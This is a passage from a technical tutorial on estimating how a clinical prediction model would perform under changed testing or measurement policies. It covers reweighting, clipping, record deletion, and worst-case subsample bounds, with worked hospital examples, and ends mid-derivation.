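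The shift can differ between patients. An analyst who expects the new hospital to cut back mainly on healthy patients can use one δ for the sick and another for the healthy, or let δ vary with age.

Kennedy (2017) had already proposed the same idea in research on treatment effects. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by a fixed number. (A propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment.) Kennedy's formula is the one above, except that his δ is the multiplier and the δ of Thams and colleagues is its logarithm, so "no change" is δ = 1 in his notation and δ = 0 in theirs. A multiplier of 1.5 raises a 25% chance of treatment to 33% and a 5% chance to 7.3%. Kennedy estimated average outcomes and applied the method to the effect of imprisonment on whether people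 marry. A policy-shift test estimates the model's average loss instead.

Kennedy designed incremental interventions to avoid the support requirement. They multiply the odds of treatment by δ, which leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so he doesn't need to estimate how treatment would affect people who never receive it. But if the new hospital will test patients whom the old one never tested, no value of δ describes its policy, and the forecast doesn't cover it. Kennedy says that incremental interventions are usually better for describing how outcomes vary with treatment intensity than for recommending a treatment policy.

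### The laboratory example by hand

Thams and colleagues illustrate log-odds shifts with a simulated example small enough to reweight by hand, in which half of all patients have a disease. Doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Test results are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. The model's only inputs are whether a doctor ordered the test and, if so, the result. Disease status is the only variable in Z.

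Among untested patients, 27% are sick, so the model classifies all of them as healthy and misses every sick one. Among tested patients, 73% are sick, so the model classifies a patient as healthy only on strong evidence, a test result below −1. It correctly classifies 93% of the tested sick patients but only 31% of the tested healthy ones. Overall, it classifies 75% of patients correctly.

If the model moves to a hospital that tests 30% of patients instead of 50%, we can find δ by trial and error. With δ = −1, the testing rates are 50% for the sick and 12% for the healthy, or 31.0% overall, which is slightly too high. With δ = −1.1, the overall rate is 29.2%, which is too low. With δ = −1.05, the rates are 49% and 11%, or 30.1% overall, which is close enough. The weights are the ratios of new to old probabilities. For tested sick patients, the weight is 0.488 / 0.731 = 0.67.

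| Patients | Share now | Weight | Share under the new policy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 36.6% | 0.67 | 24.4% | 93% |
| Sick, untested | 13.4% | 1.91 | 25.6% | 0% |
| Healthy, tested | 13.4% | 0.42 | 5.7% | 31% |
| Healthy, untested | 36.6% | 1.21 | 44.3% | 100% |

Accuracy under the new policy is 0.244 × 93% + 0.256 × 0% + 0.057 × 31% + 0.443 × 100% = 69%, which matches the figure Thams and colleagues report. The model does better on healthy patients because it classifies the untested ones correctly. But the share of patients who are sick and untested nearly doubles, and the model misses all of them.

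With δ = +1.05, doctors test 89% of the sick and 51% of the healthy, and accuracy is 74%. The model now misses fewer sick patients but raises more false alarms. These two effects nearly cancel, and a smaller increase in testing would even improve accuracy slightly. So the direction of a policy shift can matter as much as its size, and an analyst who is unsure of the direction should run both. (Searching over many values of δ for the worst one is a harder problem.)

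### How much data is left after weighting

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few records do much of the work. The common measure of this is the effective sample size. The idea goes back to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong, though the report does not contain the formula that analysts now use:

Effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

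The effective sample size equals the number of records when all weights are equal. If one record out of 1,000 has a weight of 500 and the others have 0.5, the effective sample size is about 4. In the laboratory example with δ = −1.05, it is about 83% of the number of records, or roughly 825 for 1,000 records.

Elvira and colleagues argue that this formula poorly approximates the number of records collected directly under the new policy that would give an equally precise estimate. One objection is that it uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being averaged. In the laboratory example, if we know the weights exactly and divide by their sum, the estimate of accuracy is about as precise as one from 690 patients, rather than the 825 the formula gives. This is because the heaviest weights fall on untested sick patients, and the model is wrong about all of them.

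They also point out that the formula cannot detect an estimate with infinite variance. A similar failure can happen with ordinary hospital data. Suppose doctors test one in 10,000 patients of a certain kind, and the analyst wants to forecast a policy of testing everyone. Each tested patient of that kind would have a weight of 10,000, but a sample of 1,000 records will probably contain none. The remaining weights and the effective sample size then look moderate, although the forecast uses no information about these patients. Checking the average weight within each kind of patient would reveal the gap, because the average would be 0 for this group instead of 1.

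### When the weights explode

A patient's weight is large when the decision made for them is common under the new policy but rare under the present one. Under a policy of testing everyone, each tested patient gets a weight of 1 / p, where p is their chance of being tested under the present policy, so a patient with a 1% chance counts as 100 people. In the laboratory example, the largest weight under universal testing is only 3.7, the effective sample size is 39% of the data, and accuracy falls to 62%.

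Log-odds shifts produce less extreme weights. With a shift of δ, no weight can exceed e^|δ|, however small p is. For δ = ±1.05, the limit is 2.9. Kennedy similarly describes his own estimator as immune to extreme weights as long as the multiplier is not very large.

Unlike the weights for a yes-or-no decision, those for a continuous variable don't level off as the shift grows. Thams and colleagues simulated two shifts 1,000 times each, one in test ordering and one in the average age of patients. The reweighted estimates stayed very close to the truth for test ordering, but for age their variance grew dramatically as the shift became larger. The same problem would arise with a policy that changed a drug dose or a waiting time. If such a variable follows a bell curve and its mean moves by δ standard deviations, the weight on a case x standard deviations from the old mean is exp(δx − δ²/2),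 which has no upper bound. The effective share of the data is then about e^(−δ²) in theory, which is 37% for a shift of one standard deviation, 1.8% for two and 0.01% for three. By comparison, a shift of δ = 2 in the log-odds of testing leaves 60% of the data in the laboratory example, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable. For continuous variables, Thams and colleagues offer a quadratic approximation that needs no weights.

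Repeated decisions make estimation harder. If doctors decide every day whether to repeat a test, the weight of a patient's record is the product of the daily weights, so ten independent decisions that each leave 83% of the data would together leave about 15%. Repeated decisions also worsen the support problem. Kennedy calculates that even in a simple randomized trial with ten yes-or-no treatment decisions, it would take nearly 12,000 patients to be 99% sure of seeing every possible sequence. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, consider small shifts in the odds of treatment especially useful in this setting.

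Extreme weights can also make the confidence interval too narrow. In simulations, *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) found that a standard variance formula often substantially understated the uncertainty when weights were extreme. A specialised bootstrap was more conservative and sometimes overstated the uncertainty.

### What clipping costs

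Analysts usually clip large weights by setting any weight above a chosen limit to that limit. This reduces the variance but introduces bias, because it underweights records that the new policy would make more common. If the model does badly on those records, clipping makes the forecast too optimistic.

Suppose the analyst in the laboratory example clips the weights at 1.5 and then rescales them to average 1. Only the weights for untested sick patients reach the limit. The estimated accuracy is 73% instead of 69%, so clipping removes two-thirds of the estimated fall. An analyst would not normally clip weights this mild, but clipping larger weights causes the same kind of bias. Thams and colleagues clipped weights at the 99th percentile when they shifted the mean of three continuous variables. The estimates varied less, but their median error moved further from zero.

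*Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) gives an upper bound on the bias from clipping weights. The bound is the average, across records, of the change in each record's weight multiplied by its influence on the estimate. Clipping a few records with little influence therefore does little harm, but clipping many can do a lot. In one simulated comparison of treatment strategies with 2,000 patients, from *Risk-set reconstruction balance* (2026), the confidence intervals contained the true value 93.7% of the time when the models were correct. Clipping at the 95th percentile reduced this coverage to 61.5%. Leaving the weights unclipped is not a safe default either, since coverage without clipping was 50% in a separate scenario with extreme weights.

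Clipping sometimes makes almost no difference. In a simulation of online advertising, *Beyond IPS* (2026) found that limits of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another. All three beat an unweighted model by 4.1 to 8.2 points when the effective sample size was 20% to 40% of the data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested limits of 5, 10 and 50 on data where no weight exceeded 50, and the median change in error was zero. Estimates with a large maximum weight tended to have larger errors, but clipping didn't fix them because the old and new policies overlapped too little. An analyst who clips should at least report the forecast at several limits. If the forecast changes a lot between them, the data probably can't show how the model will perform under the new policy, and may only support a forecast for a policy closer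 to the old one.

### Modelling the loss instead of the policy

Another way to avoid large weights is to estimate μ(w, z) directly. The analyst fits a second model that predicts the first model's loss from W and Z, then averages its predictions under the new policy. In the laboratory example, this means putting the four accuracies into the sum, which gives the same answer as weighting. The two methods differ once Z contains too many variables for simple counting. Boyer and colleagues suggest that weighting may be preferable when the analyst knows a lot about how staff make the decision, or when the outcome is very rare. Modelling the loss may be preferable when the process behind the outcome is better understood, but the loss model may produce confident-looking predictions for kinds of cases that were rare in its training data.

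A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a loss model. It adds a weighted average of the loss model's errors to the average predicted loss. For a policy of giving everyone the same treatment, Boyer and colleagues show that the estimate converges to the correct value if either the policy model or the loss model is correct.

Log-odds shifts don't have this protection. The new policy is a modified version of the old one, so if the analyst has fitted the old policy incorrectly, the new one is wrong too, even if the loss model is perfect. Kennedy shows that a combined estimate is still worthwhile because it is less sensitive to small errors in the two models. He also recommends splitting the sample, fitting the models on one part and applying them to the other, then swapping the parts. This lets the analyst use flexible machine-learning methods that would otherwise overfit.

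### Which performance measures can be reweighted

The formula works directly for any measure that is an average over individual cases. These measures include accuracy, squared error (called the Brier score when the forecasts are probabilities) and log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome).

The AUROC is different because it depends on pairs, each with one sick and one healthy patient. For a closely related measure for survival times, Keogh and van Geloven weight each pair by the product of its two patients' weights. In the laboratory example, a pair of untested patients has a weight of 1.91 × 1.21 = 2.31. The model gives both patients the same forecast, so it can't rank them, and the pair scores one half. Such pairs rise from 20% to 45% of the total when δ = −1.05, and the AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.70. Multiplying weights also makes the extreme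 ones more extreme, so an AUROC can be unstable even when the accuracy estimate is stable. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) applies a similar approach to trial data, using separate weights to reconstruct the group that would have the outcome without the intervention and the group that would not.

To estimate the calibration curve, Keogh and van Geloven sort patients into groups by forecast, for example ten groups of equal size, and compare the average forecast in each group with the weighted frequency of the outcome. The untested patients in the laboratory example form one such group. Their forecast is 27%, but 37% of them are sick under the new policy. Every group needs enough data, so analysts should check the effective sample size in each one. The spreadsheet must also include each patient's forecast and outcome, because neither the AUROC nor calibration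 can be computed from the losses alone.

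## Simulating a measurement policy by removing or altering records

Reweighting leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts. The alternative is to change the records themselves. To see how a model would perform with fewer blood tests, an analyst can delete some of the tests already in the data, rebuild the model's inputs from what remains and run the model again. The steps are:

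1. Write the new policy as a rule for a single record, such as "at most one blood culture every 24 hours" or "keep each test of a healthy patient with a probability of 42%".
2. Delete every entry that the rule would have prevented, and alter every entry that it would have changed. Leave the outcome alone.
3. Recompute all the features, including counts, trends, flags for missing values and the time since the last measurement. An analyst who edits only the latest values could leave a count of five tests for a patient who now has two.
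4. Run the unchanged model on the edited records and average the loss.
5. If the rule involves chance, repeat the deletions several times and average the results. Bootstrap the patients to get a confidence interval.

In the laboratory example, where testing falls from 50% to 30% of patients, the weights for tested patients were 0.67 for the sick and 0.42 for the healthy. The analyst can instead delete tests at random, using these weights as the probabilities of keeping each test. A sick patient who loses a test joins the untested group, and the model then misses the disease. The four groups end up the same size as under reweighting, so the accuracy is again 69%.

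### Why adding tests is harder

Deleting records can only simulate less testing, because the probability of keeping a test cannot exceed 1. To simulate more testing, the analyst has to invent results for tests that nobody ordered, using a model fitted to patients who did have the test. That model will be wrong if doctors chose those patients for reasons missing from the record.

The invented results also need to vary as real ones do. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) studied systems that decide which tests a patient needs. In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, they report that filling each gap with an average value, as some researchers do, generally gives biased estimates. In the laboratory example, the model's true accuracy under universal testing is 62%. If the analyst gives every untested patient the average result for their disease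 status, all these results lie above the model's cut-off of −1, so the model calls all these patients sick and the estimated accuracy is 52%. Drawing each result at random from the bell curve for the patient's disease status would give 62%.

Some models can generate whole patient histories. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports that its simulator accurately reproduced the distributions of individual laboratory results. But matching recorded results is little evidence that the simulator is accurate for patients whom doctors chose not to test.

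Using a model can itself lead to more testing. Groenwold (2020) warns in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* that a model treating missing values as a signal may lose accuracy once staff know which variables are predictive. They might, for example, start measuring those variables for everyone.

### Deleting measurements from intensive-care records

Pike used deletion to test models that predict, 48 hours after a patient enters intensive care, whether the patient will die in hospital. A snapshot model relies mainly on the latest value of each measurement. A trajectory model adds summaries of severity, trend and variability, and a pattern model further adds how often and when staff took the measurements. Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients, then tested them on 21,682 later patients at the same institution and 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals.

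Trajectories reduced log loss by about the same amount at the home institution (0.01355) and at the other hospitals (0.01446). Observation patterns reduced it by a further 0.00564 at the home institution. At the other hospitals they raised it by 0.00106 (95% CI −0.00087 to +0.00355), which is compatible with a small benefit or a small harm. When every hospital was weighted equally, the patterns raised log loss by 0.00341, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

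Observation patterns were still informative at those hospitals. When Pike trained the models on the multi-hospital data, using the patterns reduced log loss by 0.00402 in hospitals left out of training. The patterns also helped when Pike tested these models at the original institution, even with the training set cut to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that varied measurement practices in the training data may matter more than the number of patients.

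To separate measurement habits from differences between patients, Pike also deleted measurements while keeping the patients the same. One experiment tested the original models on patients at the other hospitals, keeping about a quarter of each patient's measurements. The same number was kept each time, chosen at random, weighted towards the most recent, or spread across the 48 hours. Compared with random selection, spreading the measurements out lowered log loss by 0.00721 for the trajectory model and 0.04324 for the pattern model. The second reduction is nearly eight times the improvement from using the patterns at the home hospital.

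Next, Pike deleted all measurements from the last 12 hours and compared this with deleting the same number at random. Deleting the last 12 hours was worse by 0.00708 for the trajectory model and 0.03170 for the pattern model. This doesn't isolate the effect of timing on the pattern features, because the two deletions also leave different information about the patient's condition.

The table shows results for the models trained on the multi-hospital data. Each figure is the pattern model's log loss minus the trajectory model's, so a negative number means the patterns helped. With complete records, the difference was −0.00402.

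| Measurements left | Unchanged models | After recalibration | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, at random | −0.00067 | −0.00228 | −0.00375 |
| A quarter, at random | +0.00497 | −0.00021 | −0.00413 |
| All but the last 12 hours | +0.01795 | +0.00778 | – |

Recalibration, which adjusts a model's forecasts without refitting the model, was done on records with the same kind of deletion. It restored a clear advantage for the pattern model when half the measurements remained, but not when a quarter did, and it only partly made up for the loss of the last 12 hours. Retraining on similarly reduced records restored the advantage in both experiments with random deletion. Pike concludes that the patterns had stopped helping because the training and test records no longer matched, and not only because there were fewer measurements. However, retraining made the pattern model less accurate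 on complete records, raising its log loss by 0.00354 when half the measurements were kept for retraining and by 0.01753 when a quarter were.

### Why random deletion is a poor stand-in

Pike cautions that these deletions may not resemble real monitoring, because staff decide when to take measurements partly by how ill the patient is. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) notes that doctors may also order laboratory tests because they already expect to admit the patient.

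In the laboratory example, deleting 40% of the tests at random also lowers the testing rate to 30%. But it removes the same share of tests from sick and healthy patients, whereas the log-odds shift removes few from the sick. Random deletion gives an estimated accuracy of 65% instead of 69%, which exaggerates the fall in accuracy by about two-thirds.

Random deletion also leaves the disease rate among tested patients about the same. In the invented hospital from the first section, 47% of tested patients have the disease, and the rate is still about 47% after the analyst deletes half the tests at random. A forecast made this way would therefore miss any change in how well doctors choose whom to test.

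Selective deletion solves this only if the record contains the doctors' reasons for testing. In the earlier example, half of the sick patients at each site have a severe form of the disease. Site B tests everyone, and the model detects 75% of its sick patients. An analyst there wants to predict how the model would perform at site A, which tests only severe cases. If nobody has recorded severity, the analyst can only delete half of the sick patients' tests at random. The analyst would then forecast that the model detects 75% of tested sick patients at site A, when it actually detects 90%.

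Zhou and colleagues work out when random deletion is exactly right. It reproduces the second site's data if the two sites serve the same population, omissions are random and independent at both, and the second site records every feature no more often than the first. The share of entries to delete is then

Share to delete = 1 − (share with an entry at the second site / share with an entry at the first)

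If the first site has an entry for 40% of patients and the second for 30%, the analyst deletes a quarter of the first site's entries (1 − 30/40) to match the second site's rate. When the second site records entries for more patients than the first, this calculation gives a negative number, and deleting entries cannot raise the first site's rate to match.

Zhou and colleagues also tried random deletion on intensive-care data from two real hospitals, using it to prepare training data for a model that would move from one hospital to the other. In both directions, the AUROC for predicting death was lower with deletion than with no adjustment (0.555 versus 0.593, and 0.511 versus 0.576). The estimated recording rates violated one of the method's conditions, because the receiving hospital recorded some features more often. They add that the hospitals probably had different patients and that doctors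 may choose tests according to the patient's state.

Researchers can make a deletion rule more realistic by estimating it from real gaps. *The Stationarity Bias* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses the risk of a gap at each hour of the day to determine whether one begins, then draws its length from separate day and night distributions, with an allowance for brief dropouts. The choice of rule can affect conclusions. *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026) cites research in which methods for filling gaps in healthcare data ranked differently when the gaps followed clinically plausible patterns.

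### Altering values that another site would measure differently

Sometimes the new site will record the same variable but measure it another way. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, propose a procedure for this case. The analyst states what the model should predict and for whom, checks whether the new site will measure the predictors as the test data did, and picks one that it will measure differently. The next step is to write down how the two measurements are related:

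New value = ψ + θ × old value + random noise

Here ψ is a constant shift, θ stretches or shrinks the scale, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The analyst takes plausible ranges for all three from published comparisons of the two measurement methods. The analyst then generates new measurements using parameter values across those ranges, runs the model on them and reports how performance changes.

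Luijken and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts diabetes within six years. Their test data came from 15,464 people at a Japanese hospital, and they assumed staff had measured height and weight. In practice, patients might report these themselves, which would change the body mass index (BMI) that the model uses. From earlier studies, the researchers estimated that self-reporting could lower BMI by a constant of up to 1 point (ψ), shrink it by up to 10% (θ) and add noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points (σ). At the extreme, before any noise, a measured BMI of 30 would become 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 26.

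The model's ability to rank patients hardly changed, but its calibration got worse. In extreme cases, the predicted risks were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Because the average predicted risk was only about 1%, Luijken and colleagues thought these errors were unlikely to change anyone's care and saw little reason to run a new study with self-reported BMI.

Performance could drop more in other models. In simulations with a single predictor and a million cases per dataset, noise especially harmed ranking, reducing the area under the curve from 0.74 to as low as 0.58. A constant shift left ranking almost unchanged but made the average forecast too high or too low.

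As with deletion, this method works more easily in one direction, because adding noise to a value is easier than removing it. Luijken and colleagues considered only new sites with noisier measurements and suggest that a different technique could handle sites with more precise ones. They also changed one predictor at a time and assumed that the errors were unrelated to the outcome. If no published comparison of the two measurement methods exists, they suggest a small study that measures the same people with both, which would probably be less work than testing the whole model at the new site.

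### Generating images from another scanner

A new scanner changes a hospital's images even if its patients stay the same. The usual stress test makes existing images brighter, blurrier or higher in contrast, but a different scanner may change them in other ways. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to produce the image that another scanner might have taken of the same patient. The model encodes an image as hidden variables, then decodes them with a different scanner label. Keeping the hidden variables fixed is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

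They tested this on classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each classifier was trained on images from one manufacturer's scanners, and they compared its performance on generated images and on real images from another manufacturer's scanners. The real images had the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases as the original test set. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pneumonia cases near the top.

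The generated images correctly predicted whether each classifier's performance would rise or fall. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration. For the move to Philips scanners, where performance fell substantially, the predictions were off by 0.017 on average, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple alterations. For the move in the other direction, blurring the images worked about as well, with an error of 0.031 compared with 0.032 for the generated images.

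Results for mammograms were weaker. The generated images gave the right direction of the change in performance in 96% of cases, but the correlation was 0.69, and they underestimated how much performance fell. For one of the three new scanners, all the simple alterations had errors no larger than those of the generated images. Stammel and colleagues also changed the patient's recorded sex, which gave a correlation of 0.85 for chest X-rays, but this simulates a different population rather than a different policy.

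The correlations come from small sets of related classifiers (18 comparisons for the X-ray scanners), and Stammel and colleagues present the method as a way to compare models, not as an exact forecast. The method also assumes that they have correctly specified what causes an image to look as it does. The generative model must be trained on images from the new scanner, though it doesn't need their diagnoses, so it can't simulate a scanner that nobody has used yet.

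### Choosing between editing and reweighting

An analyst who edits records assumes that a measurement doesn't affect the patient or the outcome. Von Kleist and colleagues give the example of an invasive heart examination that can cause bleeding or infection. If the analyst deletes the examination, the bleeding it caused remains in the record. The same problem arises when a test result leads to treatment, because the patient's recorded outcome still reflects the treatment. Reweighting avoids this by using patients who went without the test, but it requires the record to contain the reasons for the decision whether to test.

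| New policy | Editing | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| A strict limit on tests | Delete whatever exceeds the limit | Needs patients whose doctors stayed within the limit anyway |
| More of a test that doctors sometimes order | Needs a model of the missing results | Gives tested patients more weight |
| A test that doctors have never ordered | Impossible without outside data | Impossible |
| Fewer tests of a kind that affects care | Misleading, because the outcome doesn't change | Possible if the reasons for testing are on record |
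| A different instrument | Alter the values | Needs records from both instruments |

Editing records is well suited to simulating strict rules, such as the Philadelphia hospital's limit on blood cultures. An analyst with records from before the shortage could delete every set after the first in each 24-hour period. This only approximates the limit, since doctors who can order only one set may choose its timing more carefully.

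Editing also makes better use of the data than reweighting does. Von Kleist and colleagues consider a patient who could have a test at each of two times. If the patient had both tests, an analyst can edit the record to see what the model would have predicted with both, either one, or neither. Reweighting can use this patient only for a policy of ordering both.

The two methods can be combined when a new policy orders fewer tests for some patients and more for others. Von Kleist and colleagues run the new policy on each record and skip any test whose result is missing. Skipping tests leaves the old policy partly in place, which biases the estimate, so they then reweight the simulated cases. In their experiments on artificial data, this combination needed the fewest records to evaluate a policy that ordered each test half the time. It had no advantage for a policy that ordered every test, since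 only complete records are useful for evaluating that policy. When measurements affected the patient, every method except ordinary reweighting gave estimates far from the true value. Von Kleist and colleagues note that their methods apply directly to a model moving to a second hospital if that hospital's testing policy is known.

Rarely ordered tests remain difficult to evaluate even with the combined method. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) scores testing policies by how much they reduce uncertainty about a diagnosis. A spinal fluid test for Alzheimer's disease can look less informative than it is because few patients in the data have had one, which makes predictions based on its results uncertain. Separating this uncertainty from the kind that more data would not remove made the estimates less biased in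 simulations and on intensive-care records of sepsis, but it did not improve the ranking of the policies on the sepsis records.

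## Searching for the most damaging policy of a given size

Often the analyst doesn't know what the new policy will be. A developer who sells a model to fifty hospitals can't write down all their testing policies, and no hospital knows what its own policy will be in five years. The analyst can instead limit how far the new policy may differ from the current one, then search within that limit for the policy that most reduces the model's performance. If performance is acceptable under that policy, it is acceptable under every other policy within the limit.

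### The worst-case subsample

Subbaswamy and colleagues search for the most damaging policy by discarding test records. The analyst chooses the share of records to keep, 1 − α, and finds the subsample of that size on which the model's average loss is highest. Keeping every record leaves the policy unchanged, and keeping a smaller share allows a larger shift.

The search may select records only by the decision, W, and the facts it depends on, Z. A hospital can decide to test fewer sick patients, but it can't decide to admit only patients the model will misclassify. Without this restriction, the search would be useless because it would just select the model's mistakes. The model in the laboratory example misclassifies about 25% of patients, so its accuracy on the worst quarter of the records would be 0%, and so would any other model's with the same error rate.

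The subsample must also have the same distribution of Z as the full data. In the laboratory example, Z is disease status and half the patients are sick. Without this constraint, the worst half of the records would contain 73% sick patients, and the result would describe a different population.

With both restrictions in place, the search is easy to do by hand. In the example, 500 of 1,000 patients are sick, and doctors test 366 of the sick patients and 134 of the healthy ones. The model is correct for 93% of the tested sick patients, none of the untested sick, 31% of the tested healthy and all of the untested healthy. To find the worst 80%, we keep 400 sick and 400 healthy patients, starting in each group with those the model gets wrong most often. We therefore keep all 134 untested sick patients and 266 of the tested sick, along with all 134 tested healthy patients and 266 of the untested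 healthy. The model is correct for 555 of these 800 patients, or 69%.

This subsample looks like the records of a hospital that tests 66% of sick patients instead of 73%, and 34% of healthy ones instead of 27%. The overall testing rate is still 50%. A modest change in whom doctors test therefore does as much damage as the earlier log-odds shift, which cut testing from 50% to 30% of patients.

### The optimization problem and its guarantee

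In general, let h(w, z) be the fraction of records with decision w and characteristics z that stay in the subsample. In the example, h is 1 for untested sick patients and 266/366 = 0.73 for tested ones. As before, μ(w, z) is the model's expected loss on such cases. The worst-case risk R is then

R = maximum over h of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α)

subject to 0 ≤ h(W, Z) ≤ 1, and E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α for every value of Z

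The condition on E[h | Z] keeps the same share of every kind of patient, which is what holds the distribution of Z fixed.

Every such subsample corresponds to a policy, Q(w | z) = P(w | z) × h(w, z) / (1 − α). Because h is at most 1, the density ratio Q / P is at most 1 / (1 − α). Conversely, any policy whose density ratios all stay within that limit corresponds to some permitted h. The search over subsamples is therefore a search over all these policies, and R is the largest loss under any of them.

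The guarantee depends on the assumptions from earlier sections. If there is a hidden confounder, the loss at a real site can exceed R even though the site's policy appears to be within the limit.

Thams and colleagues work out which testing rates a given share allows in the laboratory example. If doctors now test a proportion p of a given type of patient, the new rate can be anything from (p − α) / (1 − α) to p / (1 − α), limited to values between 0 and 1. The table applies these formulas to four shares.

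| Share kept (1 − α) | Largest density ratio | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 66% to 91% | 9% to 34% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 46% to 100% | 0% to 54% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 15% |

The worst policy always tests as few sick patients and as many healthy ones as the limit allows. When the share is below 0.27, it tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do.

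A bound that covers so many policies will understate performance under most of them. The log-odds shift that cut testing to 30% of patients had a largest weight of 1.91, so a share of 0.52 covers it. Worst-case accuracy at that share is 55%, but accuracy under the shift was 69%. An analyst who knows the new policy should estimate performance under it directly.

### Choosing the share

Known differences between sites can help the analyst choose a share. In the Pennsylvania intensive-care units described earlier, the proportion of septic-shock patients who received early steroids ranged from 9.5% to 46.2%. If we ignore differences between kinds of patient, a move from the lowest unit to the highest makes treatment 4.9 times as likely, so the analyst needs a share of 0.21 or less. A move from the highest unit to the lowest raises the proportion of untreated patients from 53.8% to 90.5%. That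 is a ratio of only 1.7, so a share of 0.59 is enough.

Covering a large increase in a rare decision requires a very small share. If doctors order a test for 1% of patients, a share of 0.5 covers an increase to at most 2%. To cover testing every patient, the analyst would need a share of 0.01.

### The dual form

A search over every possible function h sounds difficult, but the problem splits into separate parts for each kind of patient. Within one kind, we rank the records by expected loss and keep the worst until we have a share 1 − α of them. Let η(z) be the expected loss at which we stop. This is a conditional quantile, meaning that among patients of kind z, a share α have an expected loss of η(z) or less. The average loss of the records we keep is η(z) plus their average excess over η(z). Averaging over all kinds of patient gives

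R = E[ (μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ / (1 − α) + η(Z) ]

where (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the laboratory example, a sick patient's loss is 1 if untested and 0.067 if tested. Only 27% of the sick are untested, so at a share of 0.5 the worst half also includes some tested patients, and η is 0.067. The sick contribute 0.27 × (1 − 0.067) / 0.5 + 0.067 = 0.57. Among healthy patients, the 27% who are tested have a loss of 0.69 and the untested have none. The worst half includes some of the untested, so η is 0 and the healthy contribute 0.27 × 0.69 / 0.5 = 0.37. The average of the two contributions is 0.47, an accuracy of 53%.

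The formula can also be derived in one line. For any permitted h and any function η of Z,

E[hμ] / (1 − α) = E[h(μ − η)] / (1 − α) + E[η] ≤ E[(μ − η)₊] / (1 − α) + E[η]

The equality holds because h averages 1 − α for every kind of patient, and the inequality holds because h lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at least R for any η. It equals R when η is the conditional quantile and h is 1 for everything above η and 0 for everything below. So instead of maximising over h, the analyst can minimise the right-hand side over η. This minimisation, called the dual of the original problem, is ordinary quantile regression, for which software is widely available.

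*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies the version in which nothing is held fixed, so η is a single number. It notes that investors measure a portfolio's risk with the same average of the worst cases, which they call conditional value-at-risk.

### Why plugging in a fitted model gives the wrong answer

The test records contain each patient's loss, but not the expected loss μ. Unless W and Z take only a few values, the analyst has to estimate μ with a loss model, μ̂, of the kind described earlier. Fitting η̂ to the predictions of μ̂ and putting both into the dual formula gives a plug-in estimate, which can be badly biased.

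Suppose that Z is empty, doctors test half of all patients, and the share is 0.5. The fitted model puts the error rate at 15% for tested patients and 25% for untested ones. The worst half is then the untested patients, and the plug-in estimate is 25%. There are two ways for this to be wrong:

- The true rates are 10% and 30%. Most machine-learning methods deliberately pull their predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting, which hides the worst cases. The plug-in estimate is 5 points too low.
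- The true rate is 20% for everyone. The fitted model has mistaken noise for a real difference, and a search for the highest loss will always pick up noise of this kind. The plug-in estimate is 5 points too high.

The same correction fixes both underestimates and overestimates. The analyst takes patients whose data weren't used to fit the model, selects those with the highest predicted losses, and adds the average difference between their actual and predicted losses to the original estimate. Suppose that estimate is 25%. If the true rate is 30%, actual losses are on average 5 points higher than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 30%. If the true rate is 20%, they are 5 points lower, and the corrected estimate is 20%.

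Setting aside records for this check would waste data, so Subbaswamy and colleagues use cross-fitting, the same splitting and swapping that Kennedy recommends. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide the test records into K groups, called folds. They used ten.
2. For each fold, fit μ̂ on the records in the other folds, by predicting the loss from W and Z.
3. On those same records, fit η̂ as the α-quantile of μ̂ given Z.
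4. For each record i in the fold left out, compute μ̂ᵢ and η̂ᵢ. Set ĥᵢ to 1 if μ̂ᵢ is greater than η̂ᵢ, which puts the record in the worst-case subsample, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Average the following quantity over all records, where ℓᵢ is the actual loss:

(μ̂ᵢ − η̂ᵢ)₊ / (1 − α) + η̂ᵢ + ĥᵢ (ℓᵢ − μ̂ᵢ) / (1 − α)

The first two terms are the plug-in estimate and the last is the correction. To draw a whole curve, the analyst repeats steps 3 to 5 for each share α. Step 2, the slowest fit, doesn't involve α, so it runs only once per fold.

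A little algebra shows what the estimate amounts to. The predictions μ̂ᵢ cancel, leaving

ĥᵢ ℓᵢ / (1 − α) + η̂ᵢ × (1 − ĥᵢ / (1 − α))

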